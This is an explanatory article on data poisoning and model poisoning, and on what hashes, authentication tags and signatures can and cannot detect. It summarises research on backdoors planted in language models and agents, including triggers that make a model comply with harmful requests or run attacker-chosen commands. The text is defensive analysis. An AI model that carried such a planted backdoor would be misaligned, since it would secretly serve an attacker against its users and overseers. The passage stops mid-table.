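# Data Poisoning and Model Poisoning in Machine Learning, and What Symmetric-Key Cryptography Can Do About Them

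## How training depends on data, and what a cryptographic integrity check compares

Machine-learning systems get their behaviour from data. A developer collects examples and runs a training program on them to produce a model. The model is a file of numbers, called parameters, which fixed code uses to turn an input such as an email into an output such as "spam". In data poisoning, an attacker adds, alters or relabels training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the parameters themselves. Either attack can make a model worse overall or plant a behaviour that stays hidden until the attacker uses it.

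Cryptography has a well-understood method for detecting whether a file has changed. Someone computes a short value from the file and a secret key, stores it, and computes it again later. If the two values differ, something has changed. The method works on training sets and models as on any other file, and it detects much tampering. It does not detect harmful data that was already in the file when the first value was computed.

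### Learning from examples

Training is a search for parameters that make the model's error small. In supervised learning every example x comes with a label y, the answer the developer wants. Write f(x; θ) for the model's output on x with parameters θ, and ℓ for a loss function, which gives a large number when the output is far from the label and a small one when it is close. Over n examples, the training program looks for the θ that makes

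L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

as small as possible. For a neural network it does this in many small steps, each time working out which slight change of the parameters would lower L and making that change. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start from raw text without human labels. The task is to predict the next word, and the text already contains it, so the text supplies its own labels. Developers then usually go on to train the model on smaller sets that people have written or graded.

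The formula includes the training examples but has no term for what the developer intended. Suppose a spam filter has a single parameter p, its estimate of the chance that a message containing the word "invoice" is spam, and the training set holds 42 such messages, 2 of them spam and 40 legitimate. With squared error as the loss, training minimises 2(1 − p)² + 40p², which gives p = 2/42, about 5%. A spammer then sends 60 junk messages containing "invoice", the recipient marks them all as spam, and the filter retrains. The minimum moves to p = 62/102, about 61%, and the filter starts sending real invoices to the junk folder.

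The training program worked correctly, and all 60 new labels were right. This is therefore a small case of clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example still has a label that a human checker would call correct.

A spammer with access to the disk that holds the filter could get the same result faster by overwriting 0.05 with 0.61. The owner of a toy filter with one parameter might notice. Real models can have billions of parameters, almost none with a meaning as clear as that of p, and nobody can spot a wrong one by reading the file. The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued *AI Data Security* (2025) jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance makes the general point that anyone who tampers with training data can also change how the model decides, because training derives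 the model's rules from those examples.

### Attacks during training and after it

Much of the vocabulary for these attacks now comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. Data poisoning and model poisoning belong to the training stage. An attacker who can tamper with the training code, for instance with its random number generator, can also poison a model without altering the training data.

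After training, an attacker can manipulate the model's inputs without changing the training data or the parameters. In the toy filter before the poisoning, "invoice" is a strong sign of legitimate mail, so a spammer can add the word to a message to improve its chances of getting through. In the taxonomy, this is evasion. Prompt injection is a similar problem for language models, in which text in the input overrides the developer's instructions. Checking the training set or the model file for changes doesn't help, because both attacks leave them unchanged.

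The same padded email can evade a spam filter when it arrives and poison the filter when it later retrains on that email, and the early history does not clearly separate the two. Around 2004 spammers were padding their messages with innocent words, a trick called "Bayes poison" after the statistical method the filters used, mostly to get past filters that were already trained. But in two tests that year, which added common English words to the spam used for both training and testing, a filter's precision (the share of messages it flagged that really were spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one and from 94% to 84% in the other. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, and the poisoning of spam filters to 2008. The 2008 attack, much like the invoice example, used spam containing long runs of words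 from legitimate mail, which made the filter reject good messages.

Attackers who poison a model have one of three aims. The crudest is to make the model so bad on all inputs that people stop using it, which the taxonomy calls availability poisoning. Flipping labels can achieve this, though the attacker may have to flip them in a large share of the training set. The damage shows up in ordinary performance figures, so an owner who measures accuracy will usually notice it, though perhaps only after paying for the training run.

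Targeted poisoning aims to cause errors on a few chosen cases, such as one particular program that the attacker wants a malware detector to miss. Accuracy figures are close to useless for detecting these attacks. Most test sets will not include the chosen program, and if a test set of 10,000 files does, the attack changes measured accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". Researchers mostly study them in the clean-label setting, where the attacker does not control the labels, because an attacker who does can easily teach the model the error by inserting a few mislabeled examples. This setting is realistic for malware detection, where anyone can submit files to a threat-intelligence service but the service assigns the labels.

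A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which may be a small patch in an image, a word, or a physical object such as a pair of sunglasses. The attacker needs access to the training process to plant the association, and later to an input to add the trigger. On inputs without the trigger, the model can perform as well as a clean one. Researchers therefore report both ordinary accuracy and the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended.

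People use the term "model poisoning" for two different kinds of attack. Most of the research concerns federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them into one shared model. The attacker is a participant, or someone who has taken over a participant's machine, and sends harmful updates. The term also covers tampering with a finished model, or supplying one that was bad from the start. Many developers build on models that someone else trained, and Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors in such a model can survive further training by the developer who downloads it. A cryptographic check detects tampering with a finished file after its owner has protected it, but not a harmful update from a registered participant, because that update carries valid credentials.

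### Hashes, authentication tags and digital signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of practically any length into 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same result. Anyone can check a file by computing its hash again and comparing the result with the original hash. But an attacker who can replace a dataset can also compute the hash of the replacement. If the original hash is stored in the same folder, the attacker can replace that too, and the check will pass. NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't* advises against using a hash alone for this purpose unless the risk of such a substitution is very low. A hash alone is useful when the person checking the file gets the original hash from a source that the attacker cannot change.

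An authentication tag, which the standards call a message authentication code or MAC, closes that gap with a symmetric key, a secret shared by the party protecting the data and the party checking it. The protecting party computes a tag from the data and the key (HMAC is the standard way to build one from a hash). The checking party recomputes the tag from the current data and compares the two. Anyone who has the key can produce a tag that matches altered data, but nobody else feasibly can. Suppose a data team, a training team and an auditor share one key. The auditor can confirm that the dataset still matches its tag, but cannot tell which of the two teams made the tag or prove to an outsider that the auditor did not make it.

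A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. Only someone with the private key can make a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it, so a publisher can sign a model once for thousands of strangers to verify. A signature can also serve as evidence of who signed, which a tag cannot do when several parties hold its key. A signature takes more computation than a tag, and the person checking it has to be sure that the public key belongs to the publisher.

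### Tagging time

All three methods check only whether data has changed between two specified times, which is how NIST describes data integrity. NIST adds that MACs do not detect errors that occurred before the MAC was first generated. The tagging time is the earlier of the two times, when someone computes the hash, tag or signature.

Suppose a company freezes the training set for its spam filter on Tuesday and computes a tag over it. Record 4,017 is a phishing email labeled "spam". If an intruder changes the label to "legitimate" on Wednesday, the tag the training team recomputes on Friday differs from Tuesday's, and the team stops the run. If the intruder changes the label on Monday instead, it is already wrong when the company computes the tag. Nothing changes afterwards, so the two tags match on Friday.

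The team has the same file on Friday in both cases, byte for byte, and it would do the same damage to the filter. The file fails the check in one case and passes in the other because the check tests only whether Friday's bytes equal Tuesday's, not whether the label is right.

Friday's check also cannot detect a swap made after it but before the training program reads the file. A failed check does not prove an attack, because correcting a mislabelled record changes the bytes, and so does converting a text file from Windows to Unix line endings. The company has to compute a new tag after every legitimate edit, and later checks compare the file with its state when that tag was computed. If an employee fixes a typo on Thursday and computes a new tag without first checking the old one, the new tag also covers Wednesday's tampering, and Friday's check passes.

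A check of this kind also cannot prevent changes to the data. According to *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a data integrity service can only detect and report them. Somebody has to run the check and refuse to train when it fails.

### Two meanings of "data integrity"

Writers on cryptography generally use "data integrity" for the narrow property. Shirey defines it as the property that data has not been changed, destroyed or lost in an unauthorised or accidental manner. Shirey distinguishes this from whether the information that the data represents is correct ("correctness integrity") and whether its source deserves trust ("source integrity"). Even this definition covers changes that a tag check can miss. Monday's intruder made an unauthorised change, so the training set had lost its integrity in Shirey's sense, but the tag still matched on Friday.

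People who write about data management often use "integrity" in a much wider sense. The joint guidance from NSA and its partners uses a definition from a lexicon of the US intelligence agencies, in which data integrity is the degree to which one can trust data, given its provenance (the recorded history of where it came from and who changed it) and its conformity with the rules about how it relates to other data. The definition narrows to the absence of unexpected changes only for data in transit. NIST's online glossary lists both wide and narrow definitions. One entry for "integrity" requires only that every modification was authorised, while another includes preserving the data's original quality and accuracy.

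The distinction matters because the two properties require different tools. The guidance gives the wide definition in a footnote to its recommendation to use checksums and cryptographic hashes, which can establish only that the bytes are unchanged. An organisation could follow that one recommendation fully, record that it has "verified data integrity", and still train on a set full of Monday's labels. Establishing the wide property takes other work, some of which the guidance also recommends, such as tracking where data came from and examining it before taking it in.

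The NIST taxonomy uses "integrity" in another sense. It defines an "integrity violation" as an attack that makes an AI system produce outputs that serve the attacker, whether or not any file was altered. For example, an attacker could submit carefully chosen samples to a malware detector's operators through the ordinary route so that the retrained detector misses one program. This would be an integrity violation even if the stored samples stayed exactly as they arrived and their tags still matched.

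## Estimating what altered training data can do to a model

The less data an attacker has to change, the more thoroughly a training set needs protection. Published attacks have needed far less than a tenth of the data, so even a few gaps in the checks can matter. A 2012 attack on a simple classifier added one example to a hundred, and a 2025 attack on a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) used 250 documents. These numbers are specific to the attacks and models tested, and experiments from 2026 show that they can change a great deal when the attacker targets a different behaviour.

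### One false example

Take a classifier whose inputs are single numbers. Class A has training examples at 0, 1 and 2, and class B at 8, 9 and 10. Training computes the two class means, 1 and 9, and the classifier assigns any new point to the class with the nearer mean. The boundary lies halfway between the means, at 5.

An attacker adds one false example of A at 25. A's mean moves from 1 to (0 + 1 + 2 + 25)/4 = 7 and the boundary moves from 5 to 8, so the classifier now assigns new points at 6 and 7 to A instead of B. The false example has this effect even though the classifier assigns it to B, since 25 is nearer to B's mean of 9 than to A's new mean of 7. At 45, it would have moved A's mean to 12, past B's, and the classifier would assign all six genuine examples to B.

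If a class has n examples with mean m, adding one at x moves the mean by (x − m)/(n + 1), which here is 24/4 = 6. If A had 3,000 genuine examples instead of three, one false example would shift the mean by less than 0.01, and the attacker would need 1,000 false examples at 25 to move the boundary to 8 again. In this classifier, clean data dilutes the poison, so the effect depends on the share of examples that are poisoned rather than their number.

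### The attacker's optimisation problem

Ordinary training solves one minimisation. Poisoning wraps a second problem around it, because the attacker chooses data with an eye to what training will make of it:

maximise G(θ*(P)) over all permitted P, where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P)

D is the set of genuine examples and P the set of poisoned ones. The defender trains on both, D ∪ P. L and θ are the training loss and the model's parameters, as before, and θ*(P) is the parameters that training produces when the attacker contributes P. G measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. "Permitted" means within the attacker's limits, such as a maximum number of examples or no control over the labels. An attacker who alters existing examples also removes the originals from D.

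On the number line, θ is the pair of means, L is the average squared distance from each example to its class mean, and P is a single point labelled A. G depends on the attacker's aim. If the aim is to ruin the model generally, G is the model's loss on a fresh sample of ordinary data. If the aim is to make the model fail on one chosen case, G is high when the model gets that case wrong. For a backdoor, G is high when the model gives the attacker's answer on inputs with the trigger and the correct answer on all others, so that it still does well on the owner's accuracy tests.

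Testing each candidate P requires a new training run, so the problem takes a lot of computation to solve. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found a way around this for one type of classifier. A support vector machine places its boundary to leave the widest possible margin between two classes, and the boundary shifts smoothly when a training example moves a little. The researchers could therefore calculate which small change to an attack example would raise the loss on a separate validation set, make that change, update the boundary and repeat.

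Biggio and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, training on 100 images to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they show, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each attack began with a copy of a genuine image under the wrong label, and the optimised version did much more damage than mislabelling alone. It also looked less mislabelled. For example, the foot of a 7 labelled "1" straightened until the digit resembled a 1. The training sets were tiny and the attacker knew all of them, although the researchers argue that an attacker could use a similar sample instead. They also had to limit how far the attack image could stray from real data, because with the simplest form of the classifier the loss kept growing as the image moved further away, much as it does when the false example moves from 25 to 45.

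### Wrong labels, correct labels and triggers

Label flipping changes the labels but not the inputs. If the attacker relabels B's example at 8 as A, the means become 2.75 and 9.5 and the boundary moves to 6.125. One flip changes both means because B loses an example and A gains one. The effect depends on which example is flipped, since relabelling the one at 10 instead moves the boundary only to 5.875. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an attack by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the flips that maximise a support vector machine's error. This is the two-level problem with P restricted to label changes.

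A person can in principle find flipped labels by comparing them with the inputs. This check fails against clean-label poisoning, in which every label is correct. *Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi et al., 2018) describes such an attack on a deep network, which turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that its last layer converts into an answer. The attacker picks one image for the finished model to misread, say a particular aeroplane, then changes the pixels of a frog picture very slightly. A person still sees a frog and labels it "frog", but the network computes nearly the same features as for the aeroplane. To fit that label, training shifts the boundary between frogs and aeroplanes until those features lie on the frog side, and the aeroplane usually ends up there too. Because the aeroplane image is not in the training set, training does not correct the error.

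*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a version in which several altered frogs surround the aeroplane in feature space. According to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), the method is reliable when the attacker has access to the network that computes the features, but other networks compute different features, and in those the frog may be far from the aeroplane.

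A backdoor attack teaches the model a new rule. *Diversity Matters* (2026) gives a compact definition for the usual case with false labels. From N training examples the attacker picks a set S of at most rN, where r is the poisoning rate, and the training set becomes

(D without {(xⱼ, yⱼ) : j in S}) ∪ {(τ(xⱼ), yₜ) : j in S}

The function τ adds the trigger to an input, and yₜ is the label the attacker wants. The trigger is the same in all the poisoned examples while the rest of their content varies, so it is the most reliable clue to yₜ.

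In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) made this kind of attack widely known. Their attacker controlled the whole training run, because the developer was assumed to pay someone else to train the network or to download a finished one. To attack a network that classifies handwritten digits, they added copies of training images with a trigger, a few bright pixels in one corner, and labelled each copy as the next digit up. The resulting network misclassified 0.48% of ordinary test images, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained one. On images with the trigger, it gave the attacker's answer all but 0.56% of the time. Some filters in its first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

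They then trained a detector for US traffic signs to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. The attack succeeded 90% to 94% of the time, depending on which of three stickers was used. The detector also misread a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it on it. Average accuracy on signs without stickers was 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on unaltered data. But when one of the stickers was used in training, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

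Retraining removed only part of the backdoor's effect. Gu and colleagues adapted the backdoored US network to Swedish signs by retraining only its final layers on clean data, a common shortcut. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while one adapted from a network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The earlier layers, which this shortcut leaves unchanged, still responded to the trigger.

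### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

Until 2025, research on language models mostly described poisoning attacks by their share of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed share, large models seem hard to poison, because even 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported the largest test of that assumption up to then, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The group came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and universities.

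They trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. To the training data for each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they ran each of the resulting 24 set-ups three times with different random seeds. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

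To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 and with 500, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. It succeeded even though the 13-billion-parameter model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model trained at the standard ratio. The threshold for this attack lies between 100 and 250 documents, but they tested no number in that range.

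The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion tokens. An integrity check that skipped only a thousandth of the larger corpus would leave 260 million tokens unchecked, more than 600 times as much text as this attack needed.

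In a second series of runs, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training step, perhaps because a model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. The required number depends on such details of training, so 250 is not a general constant.

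The same held for fine-tuning, the later training on smaller sets that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Success rates passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In the largest set, that is less than 0.1% of the data. The number needed depended much more on the size of the training steps, rising from 20 at the largest setting they tried to 90 at the smallest.

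Some of these backdoors faded when training continued on clean data. In Pythia, the attack success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. The pace varied with how the poison had been mixed in, but without a clear pattern. In the Llama runs with all the poison at the start, 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero. Training against the planted behaviour, German output, worked faster. With 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo dropped below 30%, and 2,000 similar examples brought it almost to zero in Pythia. An owner who does not know what behaviour to look for should expect a smaller effect.

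### Why clean data need not dilute a backdoor

Every genuine example of A pulls the mean on the number line back towards 1, but clean text does not counteract a backdoor in this way because it does not contain the trigger. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the strength of the planted behaviour is a·s + b·t, where s is 1 for inputs of the same kind as the poisoned examples and t is 1 for inputs with the trigger. Poisoned examples have s = t = 1 and show the behaviour, so fitting them requires a + b = 1. Clean examples of the same kind have s = 1 and t = 0 and do not show it, so fitting them requires a = 0. Fitting both therefore gives b = 1, and the behaviour depends entirely on the trigger.

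Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, propose an explanation of this kind for the surprising result that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. The figure rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data. In their explanation, the network could have learned from the original data to associate the label 7 with either the patch or the shapes of the digits, and the clean images ruled out the shapes.

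The same effect appeared in language models. In one experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect alone but a strong effect when mixed with 100,000 clean ones. Training longer on the poisoned examples alone did not reproduce it. The effect required clean data that resembled the poisoned data and a minimum number of poisoned examples. An owner who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on that batch alone can therefore get a harmless model and wrongly conclude that the data is safe.

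In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) exactly solve a single-neuron model to find how strong a trigger must be when an attacker poisons a share π of one class. A trigger's strength is how far it shifts an input. If the network's features stay fixed during training, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so a share 100 times smaller requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the features adapt to the data, as they do in modern networks, the required strength grows as π^(−1/4), and the same reduction requires a trigger only about three times as strong. In both cases, a small π leaves accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged because the first-order effects on the two classes cancel. Experiments on three standard image datasets also showed that networks with adapting features need weaker triggers.

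The theory makes the findings of Souly and colleagues less surprising but does not fully explain them. It predicts that with 20 times as much clean data and the same number of poisoned examples, an attack needs a trigger about twice as strong, but the experiments used the same trigger throughout.

When attackers simply want a worse model, the damage depends on the share of training data they corrupt, so adding clean data does help. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with varying shares ε of corrupted text and measured how much higher their perplexity on clean text was than a clean model's. The increase roughly followed a power law, C·ε^a, with an exponent a that changed with model size and training time. For smooth training problems, they prove that a is generally 2, so halving the share cuts the damage to a quarter.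 The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples that carry much of the signal.

### More demanding behaviours and larger models

Making a model output gibberish is about the simplest goal an attacker could have. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and whether backdoors planted this way survive realistic further training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same objection and adds that 13 billion parameters is far below the size of the leading models. On this view, the 250-document result makes poisoning large datasets more plausible but does not show that so few documents could make a leading model steal data.

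Two experiments from autumn 2026 give evidence on whether more complex behaviours take more poisoned examples to plant. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks by issuing commands, and planted a backdoor that made it issue a hidden extra command. Over 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The outcome again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. More were needed than in the simpler fine-tuning attacks. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with the hundredfold range in Souly and colleagues, so this is weaker evidence that clean data does not dilute the effect of the poison.

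Clean data also helped hide the backdoors in these runs. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models almost never produced the backdoor behavior without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, this was true of only 7 of 27, and the others revealed the backdoor on ordinary requests.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder attack. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then trained the models on clean data in three further stages to make them into agents that operate a computer, and checked whether the trigger still made them run a command chosen by the attacker. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0.0% at all three sizes they tested, up to 4 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, which by their figures is around 500,000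 documents, the rate reached about 92% in the largest model, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The rate for single attempts was about 51%. With a different kind of trigger, the rate over 32 attempts was only about 10%.

Their results do not show that the number of documents needed stays constant across model sizes. In runs with 50,000 poisoned documents, success was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, though with one run per size, the variation may be mostly chance. At a fixed share of 0.1%, success rose steeply with size, from 13% to 52% to 92%. This suggests that still larger models could be more vulnerable, but that is an extrapolation from small ones. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Pallakonda and colleagues tested models above 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the near-constant number for simple backdoors holds beyond that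 size. For planning, 250 documents have been shown to be enough for one simple behaviour, but an owner cannot treat that number as a safe minimum for others.

### Why overall accuracy misses a rare class

Sometimes an attacker needs few changes because the model has few examples to learn from. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%, and the rest are trams, buses, motorcycles and bicycles. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5% of the dataset, made the network classify 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. A network trained on the correct labels almost never made that mistake.

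The 0.5% figure understates the attack's size. The training set held only about 182 truck recordings, and Dahme flipped the labels of about a quarter of them. The experiment used a single compact network and three random seeds, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 88% to 100%. One row in the results for larger attacks is also puzzling because it reports 192 flipped truck labels, more than the training set contained, with the same 95.7% success rate.

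Dahme reports that overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the 48 flips. This can happen because overall accuracy is a weighted sum, in which each class contributes its share of the test data times the accuracy within that class. If one class has share β and only that class gets worse, overall accuracy can fall by at most β. This is Dahme's bound, and for trucks it is 2.7 percentage points. A program that answers "car" to everything would score 84.4% on this dataset, only about three points below the trained network.

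Misclassifying trucks could lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points, but Dahme reports no fall at all. If the clean network recognised 90% of trucks and the attacked network at most 4.3%, overall accuracy should have dropped by 0.027 × (90 − 4.3), or about 2.3 points. Dahme's estimate is 2.9 points, with the share of trucks rounded up to 3%. Accuracy could have stayed at 87.6% if the clean network was already bad at trucks but mistook them for something other than cars, or if the network became better at cars by a matching amount. Dahme does not give the accuracies by class needed to check this.

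The bound limits how much overall accuracy can drop, but it does not prove, as Dahme claims it does, that overall accuracy can never reveal such an attack. Whether an owner notices the drop depends on how much accuracy varies between training runs. In a test set of 10,000 recordings, a drop of 2.3 points means 230 extra errors, which someone comparing the new model with the old one might well question. If a class makes up 0.1% of the data, getting every example of it wrong adds at most 10 errors, too few to distinguish from the ordinary differences between runs. The bound also assumes that other classes keep their accuracy. An attack that also makes the model worse at recognizing cars could lower overall accuracy much more.

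Dahme also tried a backdoor, stamping a small bright square onto the picture-like inputs that represent the poisoned truck recordings. The network classified trucks as cars 94.9% of the time, with or without the square. The flipped labels had already ruined its ability to recognize trucks, so the trigger added nothing. A high attack success rate on inputs with the trigger therefore establishes a backdoor only if the rate without the trigger is low.

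The distinction affects what an owner can detect. Per-class accuracy would have exposed the damage to the truck class in both of Dahme's attacks. It would reveal little about a backdoor like the one Gu and colleagues put in a digit network, because that network classified ordinary images of every digit about as well as an unpoisoned network did.

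## Protecting a finished model's parameters from tampering

An attacker who poisons training data has to wait for someone to train on it and can only estimate how it will affect the model. Changing the parameters of a finished model avoids both problems. The attacker can make the change after the owner has checked all the data, can test the altered model before passing it on, and may need only write access to one file. The owner cannot detect the change by reading the parameters, and the model's ordinary test scores can stay the same.

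Checking the tag when the model loads detects edits made to the stored file since it was tagged, but not earlier tampering or changes made in memory after the check.

### Edited and swapped model files

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security put one false fact into GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. They wanted the edited model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon and to answer other questions as before. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published method for changing single facts in a language model.

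ROME alters one of the model's weight matrices, W. The original model computes Wx from an intermediate result x, and the edited model computes (W + abᵀ)x, which equals Wx + a(b·x). The vector b makes b·x large when the text is about the first man on the moon and close to zero otherwise, and the vector a supplies the new answer. Many numbers in W change a little, but the output hardly changes for most inputs.

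On ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is a weak test, since ToxiGen isn't designed to test knowledge about the moon. But an owner who doesn't know which fact an attacker has changed can't tell whether any benchmark covers it.

Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", with the "h" missing. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the page warned that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI but did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the correct name, so the trick depended on users getting the name wrong. An attacker who took over the publisher's account could upload a tampered model under the correct name.

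A hash, tag or signature check detects this kind of swap, however small the edit, if the value used for comparison comes from the real publisher and not from the fake page that supplied the model. For public downloads, the publisher needs a digital signature, which several model-signing standards cover. Within one organisation, a symmetric key works well. A team can verify the publisher's signature once, compute its own tag with the key, and have each server check that tag before loading the model.

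*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes a similar routine. The model's creator records the model's hash in a manifest, a signed list of files and their origins, and users check the model against the manifest before each use. The proposal assumes that the computers and software tools involved are secure, so it does not cover an intruder on the creator's own machine.

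The check also fails on legitimate conversions. Many people download compressed copies of large models, in which someone has rounded the parameters to fewer bits. Almost every byte of such a copy differs from the original, so the original publisher's hash can't verify it. The user can only check that the copy is the one its converter released, and has to trust the converter.

Tampered parameters are a different problem from model files that run malicious code. Some formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file. Malicious instructions of this kind are ordinary malware, and the defences are to scan for them or to use a format that stores only data. Neither defence would reveal an edit like Huynh and Hardouin's, which changes only numbers. A tag check detects both kinds of tampering, but the program has to check the file's raw bytes before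 loading it.

### Models tampered with before fine-tuning

Suppose a publisher signs a model that already contains a backdoor. Another team downloads it, verifies the signature, fine-tunes the model on clean data and tags the result. The signature is valid and the team's tag matches every time a server loads the model, but the backdoor may still be there. Experiments by Gu and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors.

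The team cannot check the parameters by repeating the publisher's training either. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the parameters, even with the original data and code, and that retraining would often cost too much.

Verifying the publisher's signature protects the team against tampering that occurs after signing, but the team has to do it immediately before fine-tuning. If an intruder edits the downloaded file between the check and fine-tuning, the team trains on the edited model and then tags the result. The team cannot detect the edit later by checking the fine-tuned model against the publisher's signature, because fine-tuning has legitimately changed the parameters. Ideally, the team verifies the same copy in memory that the training program will use.

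Some teams leave the original parameters alone and store their changes in a small additional file, called an adapter. They can then still verify the publisher's signature on the base model each time they load it. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, note that a check of such a model must cover the base, the adapter and the link between them. If the link is not checked, an attacker could combine a genuine adapter with a different base model that also has a valid signature.

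### Bit flips while the model runs

A model's parameters may stay in memory for weeks after they are loaded. Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In many memory chips, accessing one row of cells very frequently can flip bits in nearby rows, a weakness known as Rowhammer. A program can exploit this to change data it has no permission to write. The model file on disk stays the same, so its tag still matches.

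The damage depends on which bit flips. In a common 16-bit number format, one bit s gives the sign, five bits give an exponent e, and ten bits give a fraction m. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)^s · 2^(e − 15) · (1 + m/1024)

A weight of 0.03125 is 2^(−5), so e is 10, or 01010 in binary. Flipping the exponent's first bit gives 11010, which is 26, and the weight becomes 2^11.

| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent, fraction | Weight |
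| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 01010 0000000000 | 0.03125 |
| Last fraction bit | 0 01010 0000000001 | about 0.03128 |
| First fraction bit | 0 01010 1000000000 | 0.046875 |
| Sign bit | 1 01010 0000000000 | −0.03125 |
| First exponent bit | 0 11010 0000000000 | 2,048 |

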